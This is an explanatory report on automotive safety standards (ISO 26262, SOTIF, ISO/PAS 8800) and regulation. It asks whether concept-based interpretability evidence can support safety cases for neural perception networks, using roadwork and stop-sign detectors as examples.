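# Concept-based interpretability as evidence for certifying automated driving perception

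## Background: perception networks, safety certification and concepts

Concept-based interpretability research links the numbers inside a neural network to properties people can name, such as "wheel", "red border" or "fog". Automated vehicles use neural networks to perceive their surroundings, and a maker has to argue that these networks are safe enough before its vehicle may drive itself on public roads. Makers already have many test results. Whether evidence about concepts can add something those results lack is a newer question that remains open.

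### What a perception component does

A perception component is the part of a driving system, usually a neural network, that turns camera images, radar returns or laser distance measurements into objects, classes and positions. A planning component uses this output to choose the vehicle's path and speed. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the automotive supplier Bosch, concentrates on networks with "dense" outputs, for example a class for every pixel. For an image of n pixels with k values each, and c possible classes, such a network maps n × k numbers to n × c numbers. With two million pixels, three colour values per pixel and twenty classes, that is six million numbers in and forty million out for each image.

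A car that drives itself on motorways might have to hand control back to the driver before roadworks. It detects the roadworks from a warning sign, which in much of Europe is a red-bordered triangle with a black figure of a person digging. The perception component has to find the sign, classify it and place it on the road ahead, early enough for a driver who is reading to look up and take the wheel. Only once the sign has been detected can the car ask the driver to take over, a request that the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls a "transition demand". Where the rules for a vehicle require such a demand, the government must also set requirements designed to give the driver enough notice, keep the car driving safely in the meantime, and ensure that it can cope if the driver never responds.

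A hand-written rule for recognising roadwork signs, such as looking for a red triangle with a black figure inside it, would fail on signs that are faded, tilted, half hidden by a lorry or lit only by headlights. So engineers collect images, people mark the signs in them, and a training procedure adjusts a network's millions of internal weights until its outputs match the marks. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety standards for software developed around "detailed programming", which an inspector can read and check step by step. An inspector cannot check a trained network this way, because it contains no line that states what a roadwork sign is.

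Training minimises the average error over the collected examples,

(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of N images, yᵢ its correct label and f the network. In the standard form of this average every image weighs the same. Safety engineers reckon differently. For them risk is exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how bad the outcome is), so a missed roadwork sign at 120 km/h ought to weigh far more than a missed parking sign. Developers can correct for this with extra weights or by showing the network more of the severe cases, as Abrecht and colleagues note, though somebody first has to know which cases those are. The average also runs only over images that somebody collected. What counts on the road is every roadwork sign the car will ever meet, and a sample of those will be thinnest where the circumstances are rare.

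Adler and Klaes put the error rate of such networks on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual remedies. The strictest grade in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety functions, has a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. The comparison is rough because the error rates date from 2022 and because a car's camera captures the same sign in dozens of successive images, so one miss need not matter. But successive images resemble each other, so if glare hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in the next.

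### When something breaks and when nothing does

A fault is something broken or wrongly built, such as a corroded camera connector, a memory cell that flips, or a programming error that swaps left and right. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by such faults.

Now suppose that the camera, processor and code all work as designed, and the car comes over a crest into low sun. Glare washes out the sign's red border, the network misses the sign, and the car continues towards the roadworks at full speed while its driver reads. The cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. Here the limit is in performance, but it can also be in the specification. Some countries put temporary signs on a yellow background, and if the requirements cover only white backgrounds, a network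 may meet them all and still miss the sign.

ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers insufficiencies of this kind. It describes how they lead to harm as a chain of events, which Abrecht and colleagues set out for perception. The chain starts with a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in a driving scenario that exposes a functional insufficiency in the network. The network then produces a wrong output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. In the roadwork case, the low sun is the triggering condition, the network's poor recognition of washed-out signs is the functional insufficiency, the missing detection is the wrong output, and driving on without a transition demand is the hazardous behaviour.

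The chain of events can end before anyone is in danger. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that means stop. If the network takes it for another sign with the same meaning, the car still stops. Likewise, a car that misses the roadwork sign may recognise the traffic cones behind it in good time. Evidence about the inside of a network therefore bears on the early links of the chain, and a claim about the whole car also needs evidence of how the planner and the other sensors handle a bad output.

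### The operational design domain and the four scenario areas

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of road, weather, light, speed and traffic conditions in which the maker intends the system to drive. For the example car, it might be motorways with separated carriageways, up to 130 km/h, by day or night, without snow or roadworks. The sign therefore marks the edge of the ODD, and recognising it allows the car to detect that it is about to leave.

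People describe an operational design domain (ODD) in ordinary words, such as "motorway, daytime, dry", which fit an endless variety of the images a network might receive. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every property of the world that matters. For example, "daytime" includes low sun even if nobody mentioned it. The maker could exclude low sun from the ODD, but then the car would need a reliable way to detect it.

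SOTIF sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas, based on whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Scenario | In the roadwork example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | A clean sign at noon, which the network reliably detects in tests |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Low sun behind the sign, once engineers have found that the network misses it |
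| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | A circumstance that hides the sign from the network and that nobody has thought of |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | A circumstance nobody has thought of, in which the network finds the sign anyway |

The table gives no specific example for area 3 because naming one would move it to area 2, but past examples can be identified in hindsight. Electric scooters arrived on the streets after engineers had assembled many of the datasets for training detectors, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on such data to mistake a scooter rider for a pedestrian, who moves much more slowly. Engineers address area 2 by improving the system or narrowing the ODD, and area 3 by searching for unknown hazards before they cause harm. They cannot eliminate every unknown hazard, so the standard calls for a validated claim that the remaining risk is acceptable, followed by monitoring in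 the field.

### What certification means, and who decides

People use the word "certification" for several arrangements that differ in who has to be convinced. One is conformity with a standard, where an assessor from inside or outside the company compares the development work with the standard's requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes such standards but does not approve vehicles. Its newest document on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), addresses the risks of AI elements in series-production vehicles, and ISO already lists it for revision. As Adler and Klaes point out, an auditor can check every work product a standard requires while the reasoning that connects those products to safety remains implicit, and that reasoning may fail when a technology breaks the standard's assumptions. A safety case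 makes the reasoning explicit in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

In type approval, a public authority examines a type of vehicle before sale, and the maker may then sell vehicles built to that type. In self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, and the authority enforces them afterwards through tests, investigations and recalls.

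The European Union uses type approval. Under rules from 2022, national approval authorities or their technical services (the test organisations that work for them) assess the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. A maker may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, starts to lift that limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at 30 km/h or less.

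In the United Kingdom, the Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", "safely" and "legally" in at least some stated circumstances, but only once a statement of safety principles has taken effect. Those principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026, and much of the wider regime still needed secondary legislation in July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Driverless passenger services need a separate permit, available since May. The government grants it, but in London, Transport for London must first consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

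The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces those standards and can order recalls, while states set conditions for driverless operation. NHTSA also takes part in the UN work on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a paper the agency submitted in October 2026 with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones.

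The United Nations does not approve vehicles either, but its vehicle forum writes rules that many countries apply. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted identical rules for automated driving systems under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not among them, and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that it would take effect roughly a month after the vote, but the formal notice sent to the treaty's members on 30 July (United Nations, 2026) allows six months for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of them object,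 the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The EU can then adopt it either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

The UN rules rest on a safety case and an audited safety management system, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts with a single pass mark for performance. A safety case can use any evidence that supports one of its claims, including concept-based findings about the inside of a network. Such findings would have no place if an authority only compared one measured number with a threshold.

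### Concepts, read out or built in

A concept is a property that people can name and annotate in an image. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review written at the automotive supplier Continental, lists the usual kinds: properties of the whole scene ("rainy"), objects ("person"), parts of objects ("leg"), and materials, textures and colours. For the roadwork sign, the obvious concepts are "triangular", "red border" and "digging figure", and an engineer worried about glare would add "low sun". The network's own output is normally a concept too, but the interesting concepts are those the output leaves out, such as "leg" when the network reports only "pedestrian".

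Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called its activations. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, every image becomes a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per number. To find a concept in a trained network, such as a red border, researchers collect images with and without one and fit a simple model that tells the two groups apart from the activations alone. The direction that separates the groups is the concept vector for "red border". Schwalbe stresses that such a vector holds across many images. The more familiar heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced one decision, explains only that decision and does not show how the network encodes information internally.

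Alternatively, developers can build the concepts into the network. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), they train the network to predict named concepts first and then to compute its output from those predictions alone. Reading concepts out of a trained network has the advantage of examining the same network that will go into the car, but that network may hold information about red borders in some layer without using it to compute its output. A bottleneck prevents this in principle, but the developers must choose the concepts in advance and label images for them. If they leave out "low sun", the concepts will not show that low sun is the problem.

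Three kinds of concept-based evidence might support part of a safety case for a perception component. Concept attribution measures how much the network's output depends on a concept. It could support a claim that the roadwork detector responds to the sign itself and has not learned to rely on the traffic cones that usually stand beside it. Concept bottlenecks could support a claim about how the system reaches its output, because an engineer can inspect the predicted concepts and the step that uses them to produce it. Concept coverage is the share of listed concepts, or of their combinations, that a dataset or test set contains. It would show whether the detector's test set includes a roadwork sign in low sun.

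## What ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of a perception network

Evidence about concepts can help a manufacturer only if some requirement calls for it. Three ISO documents set most of the requirements for perception components in road vehicles. According to the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, ISO 26262 addresses whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) addresses whether the specified function is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, the newest, adapts both to components that use AI.

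### ISO 26262 and software without readable code

Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer lists hazardous events at the level of the whole vehicle and rates each one for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly avoid the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The table amounts to adding the three class numbers, so that a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "quality management" (QM), which lies outside the ASIL scheme. Driving into motorway roadworks at 120 km/h while the driver reads would rate S3 and C3. If the car meets roadworks often enough for E4, the event reaches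 ASIL D.

The maker then writes a safety goal, for example that the car shall not enter roadworks without a driver in control. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the goal takes on the ASIL of the hazard, as do the requirements engineers derive from it. A sign detector can therefore inherit the strictest level.

Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets out how to develop software at each safety integrity level. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through Part 6 requirement by requirement, starting from the fact that its drafters expected people to write the software or generate it from a design model. Three of Part 6's central methods depend on that expectation.

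Traceability means that an engineer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. In a hand-written detector, a requirement to recognise red borders would lead to a function that measures colour along the edge of a shape. In a trained network, engineers can trace only the requirement for the whole sign. They can link it to training images and test results, but no group of weights is labelled "red border". A concept vector might partly restore traceability if the network uses the vector's direction to compute its output.

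Reviewers cannot inspect trained weights the way they inspect code, but they should still read the short program that multiplies activations by the weights, because a programming error there would corrupt every output. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, lists inspection and structural coverage among the ISO 26262 Part 6 practices that need special treatment for neural networks, and concludes that certain process requirements cannot apply to these networks.

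Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. If no requirement-based test reaches a statement, either a test is missing or the statement does something nobody asked for. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road brings statement coverage to 100%. Counting branches does not help much. In many networks, each unit passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero, which amounts to a branch, and a modest test set will take each of these branches both ways. Testing every combination of branches is infeasible, because a network with a million such units has up to 2^1,000,000 combinations. The maker therefore loses a tool for finding unintended functions.

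Much of ISO 26262 still applies. Its measures against hardware faults protect the processor that runs the network, and its software methods suit the ordinary code around the network. ISO/PAS 8800 also keeps four methods from ISO 26262 Part 6 for deriving test cases. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, lists them in a worked example. Engineers can derive tests from the requirements, from classes of inputs that the network should handle alike, from values at the edge of a range, and from experience of what tends to go wrong. For the roadwork sign, the distance at which the car must first detect it is an edge value, and low sun is a condition that an experienced engineer might expect to cause errors. The classes are harder to justify. An engineer may put all daytime signs into one class and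 test a few of them, but whether they belong together depends on how the network processes them.

BMW's engineers met a more basic limit of ISO 26262 in developing a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the framework behind the system's development and approval, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that ISO 26262 relies on engineers resolving every error they identify. That works for programming mistakes. But if the requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with a position error of at most 1 m, intensive testing will always find violations, and no improvement reliably brings their number to zero. ISO 26262 also takes the specification as given, so hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction if nobody wrote a requirement about potholes.

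### ISO 21448 and the SOTIF loop

ISO 21448 covers both gaps, unsafe specifications and components that make errors without being faulty. Its predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), mainly covered emergency braking and assistance systems that leave the driver in charge. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), extends to every level of automation, adds duties after release, and lists functions that use machine learning among those to which it particularly applies.

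Under ISO 21448 (SOTIF), engineers begin by describing the function and identifying hazards, much as under ISO 26262, but the threshold for analysing a hazard further is lower. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give an example from a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception component mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, and the car offers the feature where it should not. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated the event S2, E2 and C2, a sum of 6, so it fell under QM. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of residual risk for the same event because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. A perception component may therefore not need the demanding methods of ISO 26262 Part 6 but still need a full SOTIF analysis.

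The maker sets an acceptance criterion for such a hazard, which limits the remaining risk. One common principle is that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Another is a positive risk balance, which Werling and colleagues define as fewer injuries at each level of severity than human drivers cause.

Engineers next identify functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. They can start from a road condition, such as low sun, and ask how it affects the detector. They can also start from the detector and, if they know it depends heavily on the colour of a sign's border, list the conditions that wash out colour. This second approach requires some knowledge of how the network recognises a sign, which concept attribution might provide but test scores do not. Engineers then assess whether the car's response to each triggering condition is acceptable.

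If the system's response is not acceptable, the developers modify the function. They might improve the system, for instance with more training images in low sun or a camera that copes better with glare. They might restrict the function so that it does not operate when driving towards a low sun, or hand control to the driver sooner. After any of these changes they return to the specification, since a new camera, for example, has insufficiencies of its own.

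Engineers verify the known scenarios by testing the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuators separately, then the integrated vehicle, under the listed triggering conditions. For the roadwork sign, they would drive towards signs at many sun angles and count the misses. This gives a failure rate for each known condition, which they can weight by how often the condition occurs.

Engineers cannot list the unknown scenarios, but they can test the vehicle in traffic they did not select, on public roads or in randomised simulation, and use the rate of hazardous behaviour as evidence about circumstances nobody thought of. The manufacturer then judges whether the combined residual risk from known and unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criterion, and decides whether to release the vehicle. Monitoring continues in the field, and a newly discovered triggering condition restarts the process.

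### How far a test fleet would have to drive

*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) treats defining acceptance criteria and defining validation targets as two major steps of a SOTIF analysis. An acceptance criterion is a limit on risk, and a validation target is the amount of testing, in hours or distance, that would show that the car meets the criterion.

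Suppose a maker has to show a mean distance of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is

P(no collision) = exp(−d / m),

where m is the true mean distance between collisions. With m at exactly 3.85 million km, this probability falls to 5% when d = 3.85 million × ln 20. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the fleet has to cover about three times the mean distance, some 11.5 million km. If it does so without a collision, the maker can claim the required mean with 95% confidence, because a worse car would have had such a clean record less than one time in twenty. A single collision along the way raises the distance to about 18.3 million km.

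A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year could drive 11.5 million km in about 14 months. Severe injuries are much rarer than collisions, so the same rule calls for an impractical amount of driving. Werling and colleagues use an illustrative human record of 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show with 95% confidence that it matches this record, a fleet would need to drive 20 million hours without a severe injury or death, which would take a hundred cars 23 years of driving day and night. After retraining the network, the maker would also need to justify counting the hours driven with the old one. For a lane-keeping assistant with an attentive driver, Werling and colleagues suggest that one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, which 3,000 hours without a failure could demonstrate.

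Werling and colleagues call trying to prove safety through road testing alone the "approval trap". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also treats direct validation by mileage as infeasible and concludes that makers must break down a target tied to a particular harm, for instance by estimating separately how often a scenario occurs, how often the system fails in it, how often that leads to a collision and how often the collision injures someone. A failure that happens once in a thousand encounters is far easier to measure than a death that happens once in 100 million hours.

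BMW's framework goes further and uses redundancy to reduce the data. In an illustrative calculation, three sensors look for pedestrians and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Because a clean record does not prove that a sensor never fails, the authors estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The system fails if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian:

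p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about one miss in 91,000 encounters. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to support the same figure, so the redundant design cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

The smaller dataset is sufficient only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once in one encounter out of 10,000, the system fails at least once in 10,000 encounters, nine times as often as the formula predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues present independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes further steps to screen for influencing factors and examine dependent performance. These steps require engineers to understand which circumstances degrade which sensor, so using the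 smaller dataset requires more knowledge of the components. Redundancy is harder to achieve for reading a roadwork sign, because a radar cannot read a printed number. The second source has to be a map, roadworks data or the cones behind the sign.

ISO 21448 recommends that makers of highly automated vehicles break down the vehicle's risk limit into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues find that the standard is vague on how to do this and only mentions the essential statistical methods.

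### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

Abbaspour and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to ISO 26262 and SOTIF. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on how a manufacturer builds an assurance argument for its own project. It leaves hazard analysis and the derivation of targets for the AI component to the two older standards. Werling and colleagues criticise this because they think those standards do not supply such targets for a car whose driver may look away.

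An assurance argument for the roadwork detector would begin with the claim that the network meets the safety requirements the vehicle's developers have allocated to it, within a defined range of inputs. Smaller claims would support this one, each backed by evidence. The clause on assurance arguments in ISO/PAS 8800 covers their context, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets beside qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. In practice, evidence accumulates at every stage of the life cycle that the document describes: deriving requirements, preparing datasets, designing and training the network, verifying it, analysing its safety, and monitoring cars on the road.

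Several of the binding requirements that Hawkins lists are relevant to what happens inside the network. Engineers must trace each refined safety requirement either to a higher requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to possible influencing factors and root causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They must justify the claim that the chosen type of AI can meet the requirements. They must also report any part of the input range where the network does not meet them, so that the vehicle's developers can compensate elsewhere.

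The verification requirement is the most relevant to concept evidence. Engineers have to show that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements and also provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". For example, a roadwork detector that has learned to respond to traffic cones conforms to its requirements on every test image that shows cones and a roadwork sign together, but its response to cones is an unintended property. Tests reveal this if they include signs without cones and cones without signs. Structural coverage, which would draw attention to unrequested code in an ordinary program, does not reveal it. Concept attribution for "traffic cone" checks for it directly. However, the requirement is for confidence, so a manufacturer may try to meet it with more tests instead.

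Safety analysis accompanies each round of development. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it is meant to find faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, trace their causes, and support measures against them. They name established techniques, including fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from each part that could fail. The results feed into design changes and new requirements, data and tests. Hawkins notes that the analysis must cover the outputs of the AI system and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. That qualification matters for a neural network because its layers have no separately specified purpose against which an analyst could define a failure. If engineers knew that a layer encodes "red border", they could at least ask what happens to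 the output when that encoding fails.

Abbaspour and colleagues work through such a derivation for a component that decides whether the car is inside its ODD. From a general requirement to use diverse sensors, they derive limits such as a loss of accuracy below 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 m, and a request for a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the component's confidence falls below 0.80. After testing, engineers compare the estimated risk with a target, for instance one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the limits, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85. The derivation is a proof of concept, and it illustrates how difficult it is to turn general requirements into numerical limits. One requirement combines at least 99% correct classifications with at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications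 a second, the component makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the 99% limit alone would allow 1,800 errors.

### Where the standards name interpretability

No heading in the main clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 mentions interpretability or explainability, but the topic does appear in Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft, which covers architectural and development measures. The annex lists nine "training safety measures", and three of them, "Verifying feature selection", "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features", concern what a network has learned. Saliency maps are heat maps that show which pixels are influential. Latent features are quantities that a network computes internally, so the entry on making them interpretable comes closest to concept-based methods. Each entry is less than a page long.

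The edition published in December 2024 still has an Annex G with the same title, over fifteen pages. Its table of contents does not list the annex's entries, so it is unclear whether all three remain.

Their legal weight would be the same either way, because ISO classes the annex as informative. To claim conformity with an ISO document, a maker has to fulfil its normative parts, which use the word "shall". Informative parts explain and give examples. An assessor could not reject a detector because its maker had skipped the measures in Annex G, and a maker could not meet a requirement merely by carrying one of them out. A maker who wants to use concept evidence can still cite the annex as a sign that the drafters considered such measures relevant. Every annex in the published edition is informative, including the example of a complete assurance argument.

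Other documents do little to change this position. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives the publication year of ISO/TS 5083 as 2025. The US standard UL 4600, whose development Phil Koopman led, also relies on an assurance case.

The most extensive treatment of interpretability comes from outside the car industry, in ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). It defines explainability as a property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It separates local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern how a model typically reaches its predictions. It also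 distinguishes methods that analyse a trained model from components that are interpretable by construction. Concept vectors are a method of the first kind, and a concept bottleneck is closer to the second. The document covers what explanations can contribute to evaluation, and an annex covers concerns and limitations. But its guidance is for AI systems in general, and it sets no level of explainability that a perception component must reach.

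### A stop-sign argument without interpretability

Hawkins, a safety engineer at the University of York, gives an example of an ISO/PAS 8800 argument for a stop-sign detector. It starts from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis allows and has five further parts, which are listed in the table.

| Part of the argument | Main content in the stop-sign case |
|---|---|
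| Requirements on the detector | Detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m, place them within 1.2 m of their true position, and limit false detections |
| Requirements engineers can test | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, also under the listed ranges of weather, light, damage and obscuration |
| Data | About 52,000 images from German roads with 43 classes of sign, without the signs that do not apply in the UK, plus synthetic images for rare conditions |
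| Design and training | A log of decisions, and a choice among many trained candidates by the balance between missed and false detections |
| Verification | Tests on a separate dataset by people outside the development team, including increasing levels of artificial haze |

Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. In the haze tests, the selected detector scored at least 0.90 at haze levels up to 0.5. Hawkins suggests that if the detector fails in fog it is likely to meet, its developers can ask that the system operate only up to a certain fog level.

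None of the five parts contains evidence about what the detector responds to in an image. Hawkins points out that the example covers a single round of development and omits some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, so a real approval might still need such evidence. But the example shows that an experienced safety engineer can lay out every main stage of the argument with performance figures, data checks and process records.

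One weakness of such an argument is that the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames is an average. A detector that fails at random in one frame out of twenty will find practically every sign, because each sign appears in many frames. A detector that misses one sign in twenty completely, because the sun is behind it, meets the same requirement. Glare is a listed condition, so the tests should catch that case, but an unlisted condition with the same effect could go unnoticed in the average.

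The other weakness comes from the German images. Hawkins checks whether they match the vehicle's camera and the list of British signs, are correctly labelled and balanced, and cover a sufficient variety of conditions. Because British traffic drives on the left, most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from German ones, which the checks do not cover. If the detector learned to rely on a verge to the right of the sign, it could score well on German images and worse in Britain. Engineers could look for this dependence inside the network by treating "verge on the right" as a concept, but they would first have to suspect it and then collect images with and without such a verge.

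## What makes evidence count in a safety case

Hawkins's stop-sign argument contains nothing about what the detector responds to in an image. Whether a manufacturer could usefully add such evidence depends on how a safety case connects evidence to a claim about risk.

### Goals, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the safety engineer Tim Kelly proposed. Each goal is a claim that is either true or false. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Context fixes the scope of a goal, and assumptions are statements taken as given. Each branch ends in a "solution", GSN's term for a piece of evidence such as a test report.

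*A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) draws such a diagram for a motorway system that must recognise construction signs and hand control back to the driver.

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The function satisfies its safety requirements |
| Context | The requirement is that the function does not miss construction signs |
| Assumption | The camera works correctly, within its operating range and in the specified weather |
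| Strategy | Argue that the assumption is sufficient, and that the system copes if it fails |
| Goal on sufficiency | If the assumption holds, the network classifies each image of a construction sign correctly |
| Goal on resilience | Measures during operation detect a violated assumption and switch the function off |
| Evidence for sufficiency | Recall of 98% |

Recall is the share of real signs that the network recognises. The goal on sufficiency covers every image, but in the evidence the network misses one sign in fifty. The diagram makes this mismatch easy to spot. To remove it, the maker has to restate the goal in terms of probability.

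Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, start from the strict version, in which every input i that meets the assumptions A must lead to an output M(i) that meets the guarantee G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

No realistic network achieves this, so they ask only that failures be rare enough:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC.

AC is the acceptance criterion, and the probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the ODD. A test set cannot measure this probability directly, because it counts every image once and nobody knows exactly how often each circumstance occurs on the road. It also measures a property such as recall, while the guarantee may concern another, such as handing over control in time. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap". Statistics can close part of this gap,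 but closing the rest requires reasons to believe that the tests represent the road.

### An argument for a learned function

Below the top goal, Burton and Herd place five goals that together cover the ways in which a learned function can be insufficient.

| Goal | What the maker has to show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The input domain is well defined, the requirements on the network are complete, and its known limits are clear enough for the rest of the car to compensate | A standard vocabulary for the ODD, known triggering conditions, safety analyses |
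| Data | The datasets represent the input domain, include triggering conditions and have accurate labels | Coverage analysis, a data selection policy |
| Design | The type of network suits the task, training reduces its weaknesses, other parts of the system catch remaining errors, and the tools and target hardware do not add new ones | Benchmarks for similar tasks, tests on the car's own processor, tool qualification |
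| Performance | The network meets its requirements and has the properties they depend on, such as robustness to noise | Tests on independent data, mathematical proofs for small regions of the input space |
| Operation | Monitoring detects new insufficiencies, and updates do not make the network unacceptably worse in other respects | Anomaly detection, field data, procedures for restricting the function |

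Evidence about concepts could enter a safety case in several places. Concept coverage belongs with the evidence about data, and concept attribution belongs with the evidence about performance. A concept bottleneck is a design choice, and Burton and Herd write that if confidence in a model requires interpretability, the model should be interpretable by design.

Burton and Herd drew on earlier templates, including the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021. AMLAS divides development into stages, from defining the component's role through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment, and guides developers in building part of the safety case at each stage. The process involves many rounds of revision. Under AMLAS, safety claims about a component are meaningful only within a stated system and operating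 context.

What such an argument can achieve depends on what the maker understands. Burton and Herd consider a convincing argument possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system's behaviour well, or if the network is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they regard a convincing argument as inconceivable with current methods. A maker in that position can restrict the ODD or learn more about the network. The need to learn more about the network is the best general reason to look for evidence about concepts, and it applies more strongly to recognising pedestrians in a city than to recognising a standardised sign on a motorway.

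### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a function to do and what the specification states. Burton and Herd trace it to three causes. The environment is complex and unpredictable, the system interacts with people and other machines in ways that are hard to foresee, and decisions pass from a human who understands the situation to a system that does not.

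Engineers know what they mean by "detect pedestrians", but they would struggle to write a definition that covers a person lying on the road, a child in a costume and a worker half inside a manhole. In Burton and Herd's analysis of a pedestrian detector, this incomplete understanding weakens the goal on specification. It also makes a monitor for abnormal inputs hard to evaluate, because engineers who cannot clearly define normal inputs cannot clearly define abnormal ones either. One remedy Burton and Herd propose is to simplify the requirement so that the network has to detect every obstacle, human or not.

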